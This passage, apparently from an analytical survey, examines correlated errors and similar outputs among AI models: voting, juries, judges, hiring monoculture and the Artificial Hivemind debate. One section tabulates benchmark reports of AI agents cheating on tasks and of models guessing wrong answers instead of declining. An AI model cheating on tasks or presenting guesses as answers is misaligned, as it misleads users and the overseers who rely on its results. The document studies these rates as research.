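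Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their failure rates as everyday error rates, and the same caution applies to how often the products agreed. They conclude that consulting a second product gives little protection because the products fail identically. Their results support this for difficult cases of this kind, but don't show how often two products would make the same mistake on an ordinary X-ray. The products also may not all be independent, since Microsoft and Perplexity, another of the seven suppliers, have both used other companies' models in the past.

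### Differences in guessing and cheating

Leading models differ much more in whether they answer when they lack the knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Models may decline to answer, and the main score penalises wrong answers. The firm also reports how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly, and calls this the hallucination rate. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

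A year later, the rates of leading models differed widely. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* similarly large differences in how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those Artificial Analysis reported in October and November 2026.

| Developer | Wrong answer instead of declining | Runs with cheating |
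|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google | 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon), 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | no figure | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest guessing rate in the table and the lowest cheating rate, so these models can't be ranked on a single scale of reliability. Models from the same company can also differ widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in nearly eight times as many runs as its Gemini 4 Neon. Guessing rates can also change quickly from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

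These differences limit how many wrong answers two models can share. If neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Gemini 4 Argon can answer any of 100 questions correctly, then at their average rates Astra would give 59 wrong answers and Argon 4. They could share at most 4, even if they would have chosen the same answers when forced to guess. Astra and Opus 5.5 would give 59 and 50, so both would give a wrong answer to at least 9 of the questions. Ordinary multiple-choice tests require every model to choose an option, so they may overstate how often two models would give the same wrong answer to people who are free to accept "I don't know".

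Models that sometimes decline to answer factual questions may not do so on other tasks. In the medical cases, none of the seven products expressed uncertainty, asked for better images or declined to answer on any case it failed.

Cheating rates likewise limit how often two models can cheat in the same scenario, but they do not measure how often this happens. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cheat so rarely that they can hardly ever both cheat in the same scenario. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat so often that, if each ran once in every scenario, both would cheat in at least 14 percent of scenarios on average. Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat in the same few scenarios or in entirely different ones, and finding out which would require their results for each scenario.

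## What shared errors do to votes, forecasts, judges and hiring

People combine several models' answers in the hope that the other models will cancel out or outvote any one model's mistakes. The more the models' errors coincide, the less combining their answers helps.

### The effective number of models

Suppose *N* models estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. The variance of the average combines *N* variances with *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of size *r*σ²:

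variance of the average = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*σ²] / *N*² = σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] / *N*

The average of *n* independent estimates has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models, meaning how many independent ones would average out error equally well:

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0, the *N* models are equivalent to *N* independent ones, and if *r* is 1 they are equivalent to one. For any *r* in between, the equivalent number of independent models, *n*, stays below 1/*r* however many models are added. When *r* is 0.5, ten models are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones and a thousand to just under 2. The same problem arises with human forecasters. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) also assume equal correlations in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, which studies how quickly an average of economists' forecasts improves as a survey adds more economists.

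The formula compares the average with a typical member of the group. It does not say whether the average beats the best member.

### Rough estimates of quantities

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) applied the formula to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions and measured each error in powers of ten, so an answer 100 times too large has an error of 2.

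| Source of the answers | Error correlation | What 30 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.906 | 1.10 independent answers |
| Different models | 0.591 | 1.65 independent answers |

Even an unlimited supply of different models would be worth only 1.69 independent ones at that correlation.

Each answer's error combines the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, with a random part that varies between answers. Averaging removes only the random part. Averaging a team of 30 answers from one model typically reduced error by 1.7 percent compared with a single answer. If the answers had been scattered around the truth on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. Letting the models see one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds cut the spread of answers within a team by 93 percent but left the shared error almost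 unchanged.

Mixing different models helped somewhat more. Mixtures of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6 percent less error than teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of only its most accurate model.

All 15 models guessed too high for tiny quantities and too low for huge ones. A trend like this can make errors correlate even when models share no belief about a particular question. Two models that answered "a million" to everything, for example, would have perfectly correlated errors. Removing the trend left the correlation between different models' average errors at 0.60 to 0.69, about the same as before. Wrong answer keys also seem to account for a small part of the correlation. The rest could reflect shared knowledge or something about how the questions were written.

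These models were small, with 11 of the 15 under 15 billion parameters and the largest at 72 billion. The best model got the right order of magnitude on only about a third of the questions. Leading models would know many more of the answers, but the correlation among their remaining errors is unknown.

### Forecasts of yes-or-no events

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.771. The mean was 0.781 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

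Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise and puts their effective number at about 1.3. But the formula above gives 1.18 for three models and approaches 1.3 only as the number of models grows without limit.

The correlation says less about the models than it appears to, because all three forecasts are compared with the same outcome. Take two forecasters who know nothing. Each says 0.5 plus some independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and half the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and enters both errors, while each forecaster's noise adds only 0.01:

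correlation = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96

These two forecasters share no information or reasoning, yet their errors correlate more strongly than those of any two models in the study.

Better-informed forecasters can produce a correlation close to Spiro's figure of about 0.77 in the same way, even if they have nothing in common except the outcomes. Suppose each forecaster says 0.65 on average when the event is going to happen and 0.35 when it isn't, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. Their errors then share a part that is −0.35 when the event happens and +0.35 when it doesn't, so their correlation is 0.35² / (0.35² + 0.2²) = 0.75. Their Brier score, the average squared error, would be 0.16, making them about as accurate as Spiro's models, which scored 0.16 to 0.18.

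The figure still correctly predicts that a plain average of the three forecasts will have only slightly less squared error than one of them. But it does not show that the second and third models add no information. In the last example, the average of very many forecasts would be 0.65 for every event that happened and 0.35 for every event that didn't. Anyone who noticed this could round the averages to 1 and 0 and be right every time, although the effective number would never exceed 1.33. Spiro did not calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't, which would have removed the effect of the shared outcome. In both examples, the correlation would then be zero.

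The comparison with people has a similar problem. Spiro sets the models' 0.771 against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, citing *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) by the psychologists Mannes, Soll and Larrick. That range does not come from the 568 questions. The 2014 paper deals with judgements of quantities such as next quarter's unemployment rate. Such a forecast can be nearly exact, whereas a forecast of 0.5 for a yes-or-no event is always off by half. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites much higher correlations between experts, from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Those are not a fair comparison either, since experts can agree because they are right. A fair comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same questions, scored in the same way.

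Spiro also checked whether people had begun to adopt the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards those of the models. But both were moving towards the eventual outcome, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models. The test would have detected an effect of the estimated size only 23 percent of the time, so a small influence remains possible.

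### Votes on multiple-choice questions

Models' multiple-choice answers cannot be averaged, so people combine them by vote. The vote fails when more models choose a particular wrong answer than the right one.

Manrique and colleagues took a majority vote of their 15 models on the 305 questions about Colombian law. The vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They say this is because the models often choose the same wrong option, and they conclude that voting does not help.

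The models' accuracies ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 percent, so unequal strength is another possible explanation for why the vote didn't beat the best model. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the average accuracy was about 75 percent, and a majority of 15 such models with independent errors would have been right about 98 percent of the time. Shared errors, including those that arise because some questions are hard for everyone, removed the vote's advantage over the best model. The vote still beat 11 of its 15 members and was nearly 10 percentage points more accurate than the average one, so someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best could reasonably prefer it.

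Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and take this to mean that the group "knows" the answer even though voting can't extract it. But if all 15 models had guessed at random among the four options, at least one would have been right on 98.7 percent of questions.

### A jury of four models

Voting did better in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026). Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. A panel of that model, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then solved the same problem independently. Liu selected the solution whose answer the panel supported most and compared that answer with the most common one among the 12.

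| Test | Problems | Most common of 12 answers | Chosen by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics olympiads) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% |

The gain on GPQA was not statistically significant. On AIME 2024, the panel picked a correct solution whenever one existed, but the 20-point improvement amounts to only six problems.

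Liu attributes the advantage to less correlated errors. The correlation averaged 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between different Qwen models and 0.47 between models from different developers. Panels can also gain by including stronger models, so Liu compared mixed panels with repeated answers from single models of the same average accuracy. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024 but hardly better on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The evidence that diversity itself produced the gain therefore comes largely from the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

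An agreeing panel can also serve as a signal that an answer is safe to use. This fails when all the members give the same wrong answer, and Liu derives how often that should happen. If the models have average accuracy *a*, and their errors (1 for wrong, 0 for right) have correlation *r*, the probability that *M* models are all wrong is the product, for *j* from 0 to *M* − 1, of:

[(1 − *a*)*k* + *j*] / (*k* + *j*), where *k* = 1/*r* − 1

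Four models with 80 percent accuracy and independent errors would all be wrong on 0.16 percent of problems. If their errors correlate at 0.47, they would all be wrong on 6.4 percent, 40 times as many. If each problem has one especially plausible wrong answer, and each model gives it with probability 0.8 when it is wrong, all four would give it on 0.8⁴ × 6.4 = 2.6 percent of problems. If that probability is only 0.3, they would all give it on 0.05 percent.

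Mathematics problems with open answers should be close to the second case, because there are many ways to get a number wrong. In a case study, Liu reports that the panel was unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and on 6 of the 198 GPQA questions. In two of those six, the answers were correct but the grading program failed to recognise them. In a third, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key has it per gram.

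The zero for mathematics is too favourable. Elsewhere, Liu reports unanimous errors on 0.4 percent of MATH-500, or two problems, and on 4 percent of OlympiadBench. The six unanimous errors on GPQA look rare because the panel seldom agreed. Its unanimous answers there were right 76.9 percent of the time, which implies only about 26 such answers. On MMLU-Pro, which has fixed options, the panel was unanimously wrong on 14.3 percent of questions, and its unanimous answers were right 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 99.5 percent on MATH-500. Unanimity among four models is thus strong evidence on the kind of mathematics in MATH-500 and much weaker evidence on science and general knowledge.

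The jury study and the Colombian study used different baselines, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Liu compared the panel mainly with repeated answers from one model, while Manrique and colleagues compared theirs with the best of 15 models. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

### Judges that share the errors they grade

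Developers often use one model to grade another because expert graders are slow and expensive. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its training, so it tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given and reject right answers that it would have missed.

Kim and colleagues studied the simplest version, in which the judge's own answers serve as the key. A model's score is then the share of questions on which it matches the judge. The error in that score is:

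judged accuracy − true accuracy = same wrong answer as the judge − right where the judge is wrong

Here is a made-up example with 100 questions, of which the judge gets 80 right.

| Model being graded | Right answers | Right where the judge is wrong | Same wrong answer as the judge | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | 5 | 12 | 57 |
| Strong | 90 | 12 | 7 | 85 |

The judge overrates the weak model and underrates the strong one, shrinking the gap between them from 40 points to 28. It could never give even a perfect model more than 80. When Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company or architecture as the judge, the judges on both leaderboards generally overrated less accurate models and underrated more accurate ones. Some of the largest overestimates were for models from the judge's own company. The researchers recommend checking each pairing of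 judge and model against questions with known answers.

Goel and colleagues tested a more realistic arrangement, in which nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families marked other models' free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong without an answer key. They measured similarity between models separately, using CAPA on the multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51 against 41 percent).

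The correlation between a judge's scores and the graded models' similarity to that judge averaged 0.84. Much of this is legitimate, since accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble a capable judge. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which control for accuracy. These ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for all nine judges. Similarity to the judge accounts for about 12 to 42 percent of the variation in scores that accuracy doesn't explain.

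The partial correlations may be somewhat too high, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions is an imperfect measure of how good the free-text answers were. The study also doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher scores. Still, a judge that relies on its own knowledge would likely show this bias, and choosing a judge from another company reduces the bias only to the extent that the company's models make different mistakes.

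### Training on another model's labels

Differences between models are useful in training too. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from a smaller model's labels and often becomes more accurate than its teacher. AI safety researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

Goel and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four models of 1 to 3 billion, using 15 language tasks. The table shows average accuracy over the 180 training runs.

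| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large model before training | 75.1% |
| Small model that supplied the labels | 79.2% |
| Large model trained on those labels | 82.5% |
| Large model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The small models were ahead at first because the researchers had already fine-tuned them on the tasks. The large models gained most on tasks where they and their teacher had made different mistakes, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain.

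A teacher model whose answers differ from its student's can supply knowledge the student lacks, whereas identical answers would only confirm what the student already believed. The researchers tested this on questions that the small teacher got right and the large student got wrong even after training on correct labels. A version of the student trained on the teacher's labels instead got 42.2 percent of these right. Training on the teacher's labels also brought out knowledge the student already had, since this version got 71.9 percent right on questions where the teacher was wrong and the version trained on correct labels was right.

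A student that starts poor at a task has more to gain and also differs more from its teacher, so the correlation of −0.85 overstates the effect of similarity. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the initial accuracy gap between the two models, it fell to −0.35, which is still statistically significant but accounts for only about 12 percent of the remaining variation.

### When every employer uses the same algorithm

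In hiring, nobody combines the models' answers, but employers that use similar models compete for the same applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of hires even when the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. This can happen under ordinary conditions, without the change in circumstances that people often worry will make a shared algorithm fail everywhere at once.

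In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm picks the highest candidate still available, using either its own private ranking or the algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms. For example, suppose there are three candidates and only one is good. A private ranking puts the good candidate first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 20 percent. The algorithm does slightly better, with 55, 27 and 18 percent. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

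| The firm uses | Other firm uses a private ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A private ranking | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| The algorithm | 44.6% | 41.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Together they then hire the good candidate 82 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent if both had kept their private rankings. The rate is lower because the firm choosing second takes the second candidate on the shared list. Its own ranking would have given it an independent judgment, which might have corrected the first firm's mistake.

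The loss in this example is tiny. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly general conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the private rankings and has this effect. They do not show that every more accurate algorithm has it. If the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms are better off sharing it.

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extended the model to many firms and let applicants choose among offers. In this version, employers have even more reason to avoid a shared algorithm. When firms judge independently, an applicant needs to impress only one of them, so only the applicant's highest score matters. If there are many firms and extreme errors are rare enough, the best applicants' highest scores almost always exceed those of weaker applicants. The firms then hire nearly the best possible group, even if each firm's judgement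 is poor.

For applicants, the result is more favourable to the shared algorithm. An applicant who scores well with one firm scores well with all of them and can take the job they like best. When firms judge independently, that applicant's only offer may come from a firm far down their list. A shared algorithm does not leave more people without work, since the firms have the same number of jobs to fill, but it does change who goes without. Some strong applicants who would almost certainly have found a job under independent judgements may get no offers.

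Peng and Garg assume that all firms value the same qualities, and say their results do not address biases, such as racial bias, that a shared algorithm could spread to every employer. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) points out that Peng and Garg also start from a stable outcome, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to their current matches, without specifying how the market reaches it.

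Kim and colleagues tested these predictions with the CV ratings from their 20 models. They had each firm interview a quarter of the applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead took the top quarter as rated by a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people, and 75 percent would get none.

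Those exclusion rates don't directly measure harm, because twenty firms with perfect judgement would also agree on the top quarter and exclude everyone else. The second test, a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each, is therefore more informative. Applicants who got jobs were happiest with them when all firms used the same model, as Peng and Garg had predicted. The simulation also supported the prediction that a shared model reduces the advantage of applying widely. When firms chose at random, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who sent one, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

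Kim and colleagues measured how well firms hired in a smaller market of 30 applicants and 15 firms, for which they had rated the CVs by hand. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms were least likely to hire the best-rated applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model, and most likely when each used a recent model from one of five companies. The recent models' judgements were more alike than those of models picked at random from all 20, but they were also more accurate, and in this market the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

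## How alike models' open-ended writing is

A request for a metaphor or a slogan has no single correct answer, so researchers measure how similar models' answers are instead of counting shared errors. Models from different developers often produce the same ideas, though the best-known study overstated the extent of this similarity. Their wording and layout usually still differ enough to identify which model wrote a text.

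### Embedding similarity

The usual measure is embedding similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors that an embedding model computes for two answers:

similarity = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Here *u*·*v* is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and |*u*| is the length of *u*. The vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) both have length 3, so their similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. The similarity of (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1) is 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

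Counting shared words would miss that "time is a river" and "the hours flow like a stream" express the same idea. Embeddings give such paraphrases high similarity scores, and comparing millions of pairs takes little compute. But the scores have no fixed scale, so 0.8 may be high with one embedding model and ordinary with another. Two texts can also score high because they share a subject or a chatty tone, even if their ideas differ. A similarity score therefore needs a baseline, just as a count of shared errors does.

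Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people on creativity tests and found that the models' answers were far more similar to one another than the people's were. A model can score well on such a test and still give much the same answers as other models.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used requests from real users rather than creativity tests. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, and picked 100 for their main experiment. These included requests for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, and for a Star Wars Day joke. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. The main results cover 25 of these models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

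Individual models repeated themselves heavily. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The table shows four of the models, with each model's similarity to itself on the diagonal.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
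|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

GPT-4o's answers were nearly as similar to DeepSeek-V3's as to those of a GPT-4o version released three months earlier (0.82). GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 sometimes used identical wording, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases. Still, each of the four models was more similar to itself than to any of the others.

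Some of the requests allow less variety than the term "open-ended" suggests. When Jiang and colleagues asked people how many reasonable answers a request allowed, 19 percent of the replies were "fewer than 3" and 35 percent were "more than 20". But this explains little of the similarity between answers, which averaged 0.80 on requests that at least one person thought had more than 20 answers and 0.84 on the rest. Rewording the requests also made little difference. Average similarity was 0.82 for answers to the same wording and 0.78 for answers to paraphrases of it.

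The study's best-known result comes from asking all 25 models for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers and reported just two clusters, one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

The researchers also tested the automatic graders that developers use in post-training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that the graders' scores matched people's ratings less closely among answers that people liked about equally. A grader that gives a higher score to one of several equally good answers could push a model towards that one. But part of the weaker match is a statistical effect, because correlations shrink when the items compared differ little in quality.

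### The case against the two clusters

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged both the metaphor example and the baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They first asked 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, 50 times each. A two-dimensional plot like the original captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in these answers, so it could easily make them look simpler than they were.

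To check the ideas without embeddings, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 read each metaphor about time and note what it compared time to. They did the same with answers from 43 open models that Jiang and colleagues had shared.

| Time compared to | 15 newer models | 43 models from the original study |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

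The first column adds up to more than 100 percent because some answers contained several metaphors. Weaving is rare in the original models' answers and doesn't rank second there, although it is supposedly the second cluster.

The critique corrects the description without making the models look more original. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of metaphors:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

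where *p* is each metaphor's share of the total. Two equally common metaphors give 2, and a split of 90 to 10 gives 1.4. For the newer models the result was 6.2, but much of that came from answers that listed several options. Among answers that committed to one metaphor, 85 percent chose a river and the effective number was 1.9. Two equal clusters would have been slightly more varied than this.

Time is also a favourable example for the original claim, because individual models repeated themselves more on it than on any of the other 11 topics, which included love, food and the internet.

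### A stricter baseline

Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection, which affects the whole study, is to its baseline of answers to different requests. Such answers have almost nothing in common, so any two answers on the same subject look similar by comparison. A better baseline is pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs in the original models' answers by having an AI label the ideas and, separately, by clustering the embeddings.

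| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to AI labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to clusters | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as reported in the original study | 81% | 61% |

Two answers can therefore have a similarity above 0.8 without sharing an idea. But the original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the effect remains, though it is smaller, under the stricter baseline.

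The remaining evidence mainly shows that single models repeat themselves. The 81 and 61 percent figures come from Jiang and colleagues' analysis of repeated answers by the same model, in a test of a sampling method meant to increase variety. For competing models, the average similarities in the earlier table are 0.75 to 0.81, only slightly above the 0.70 to 0.72 typical of answers with different ideas. This is the closest comparison available, but it is rough because the sets of models and requests differ. The labelled metaphors are better evidence that competitors share ideas, although they cover only one topic.

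Another of the original measurements has no baseline. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers to each request, took the 50 most similar and found that they came from about eight models on average. They read this as a sign of convergence, since models that write differently would be expected to fill the 50 with answers from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers picked at random would come from about 22 models. The observed number lies between one and 22, and nobody knows what it would be for 25 truly different writers.

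The original study also has no human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a comparison that is common among humans. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues dispute Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that developers need to change how they train models. Jiang and colleagues had reached it after finding that the sampling method reduced repetition only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues instead tried different prompts, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and the embeddings became much more varied. Among answers that the AI labeller could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about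 35 percent with the most effective prompts. However, the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the labeller could classify fewer of the answers. Better prompts therefore seem to do more to reduce how often a model repeats its most common idea than to add new ideas.

The original authors revised their paper on 6 October 2026. They softened a few claims but still describe two clusters, and they did not cite the critique or add human answers. They acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression and that embeddings may miss some of the variety.

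The critics tested newer models and found that each model's own answers were about as similar to one another as in the original study, with an average similarity of 0.805. They accept this measurement but dispute what it means, and they leave open whether models from different developers share more ideas than people would.

### Meaning, wording and layout

Qiu and colleagues studied what makes two answers seem alike to a reader. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers from the Hivemind collection on a scale from 1 to 5, with three people rating each pair. They rated overall similarity first, and a day later rated similarity in meaning and in form separately. Both contributed to the overall impression, but meaning contributed more.

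Embedding similarity correlated with the ratings for meaning at only 0.42, and had no statistically significant correlation with the ratings for form. A sentence-level measure correlated more strongly with the ratings for meaning, at 0.61. It matches each sentence to the closest one in the other answer and averages the results, so two answers have to agree point by point to score high.

Embedding similarity can overstate how alike two answers are. Two answers to a request for an example of a linear graph (a chain of points joined by lines) had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. One answer correctly said that the two end points have one connection each, while the other said that every point has two, contradicting its own example. The first answer was also several times longer and had many headings.

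Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models using 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. Fifteen are open models from five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), with one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The others are DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. The researchers removed instructions about style and formatting from the requests and kept 279 requests for which every model gave at least 30 usable answers.

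For each measure they calculated three average distances: between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random pairs of answers to any requests. They combined these into a normalised similarity:

*N* = (random − different models) / (random − same model)

If *N* is 1, answers from different models are as close as repeated answers from one model. If it is 0, they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings, where distance is 1 minus similarity:

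*N* = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794 ≈ 0.91

The table gives some of the other results. For headings, openings and closings, the distance is the share of pairs in which only one answer has the feature.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Sentence-level meaning | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
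| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.43 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| Stock opening ("Certainly!") | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |
| Stock closing ("I hope this helps") | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The ranking supports this, but *N* exaggerates the contrast at both ends.

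At the top, the random pairs are mostly answers to different requests, which is the weak baseline that Schaeffer's team criticised. If two answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request typically had an embedding distance of 0.25, using that distance as the baseline would lower *N* from 0.91 to 0.50.

A low *N* partly reflects how little a habit depends on the request. Suppose some models always end with an offer of further help and others never do. Two models would then differ equally often whether they answered the same request or different ones, so *N* would be about 0 no matter how many models had the habit. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, treat *N* as a ranking, and report the distances next to it.

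Models are easier to tell apart by their habits of layout, length and politeness than by their exact wording. Two answers from the same model differ in whether they use headings 8 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for answers from different models. Differences in length are about three times as large between models as within one. Exact wording separates models much less, because even one model's repeated answers share few word sequences, though they say similar things.

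These are mostly small models, and five of the 18 date from 2024, so the distances may not hold for the leading ones.

### The One-Word Census

Asking models for a single word makes it possible to compare their answers without embeddings, by checking whether the words match. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." to 105 models from more than 20 developers, normally eight times each. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

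| Request | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a tree | Oak | 95% |
| Name a tool | Hammer | 95% |
| Name a flower | Rose | 92% |
| Pick a word | Serendipity | 46% |
| Name a virtue | Honesty | 23% |

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of all answers. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58 percent. The models also agreed on their second choices. For example, 91 percent of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup were mustard.

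The favourite answer's share averaged 63 percent. It would have averaged 12 percent if models had picked among the same answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text, so word frequency alone does not explain the pattern. Small or unusual models do not explain it either, because "serendipity" was slightly more common among the 87 models from major developers, at 49 percent.

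Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given those of all the others:

surprisal = −log₂ [(times other models gave the answer + 1) / (number of their answers + number of distinct answers)]

Suppose the other models gave 800 answers in a category, 20 of them distinct. An answer they gave 655 times has a surprisal of −log₂(656/820), or 0.3 bits, and one they gave 40 times has a surprisal of 4.3 bits. A model's score is the average surprisal of its answers. Each extra bit means its answers are typically half as common among the other models.

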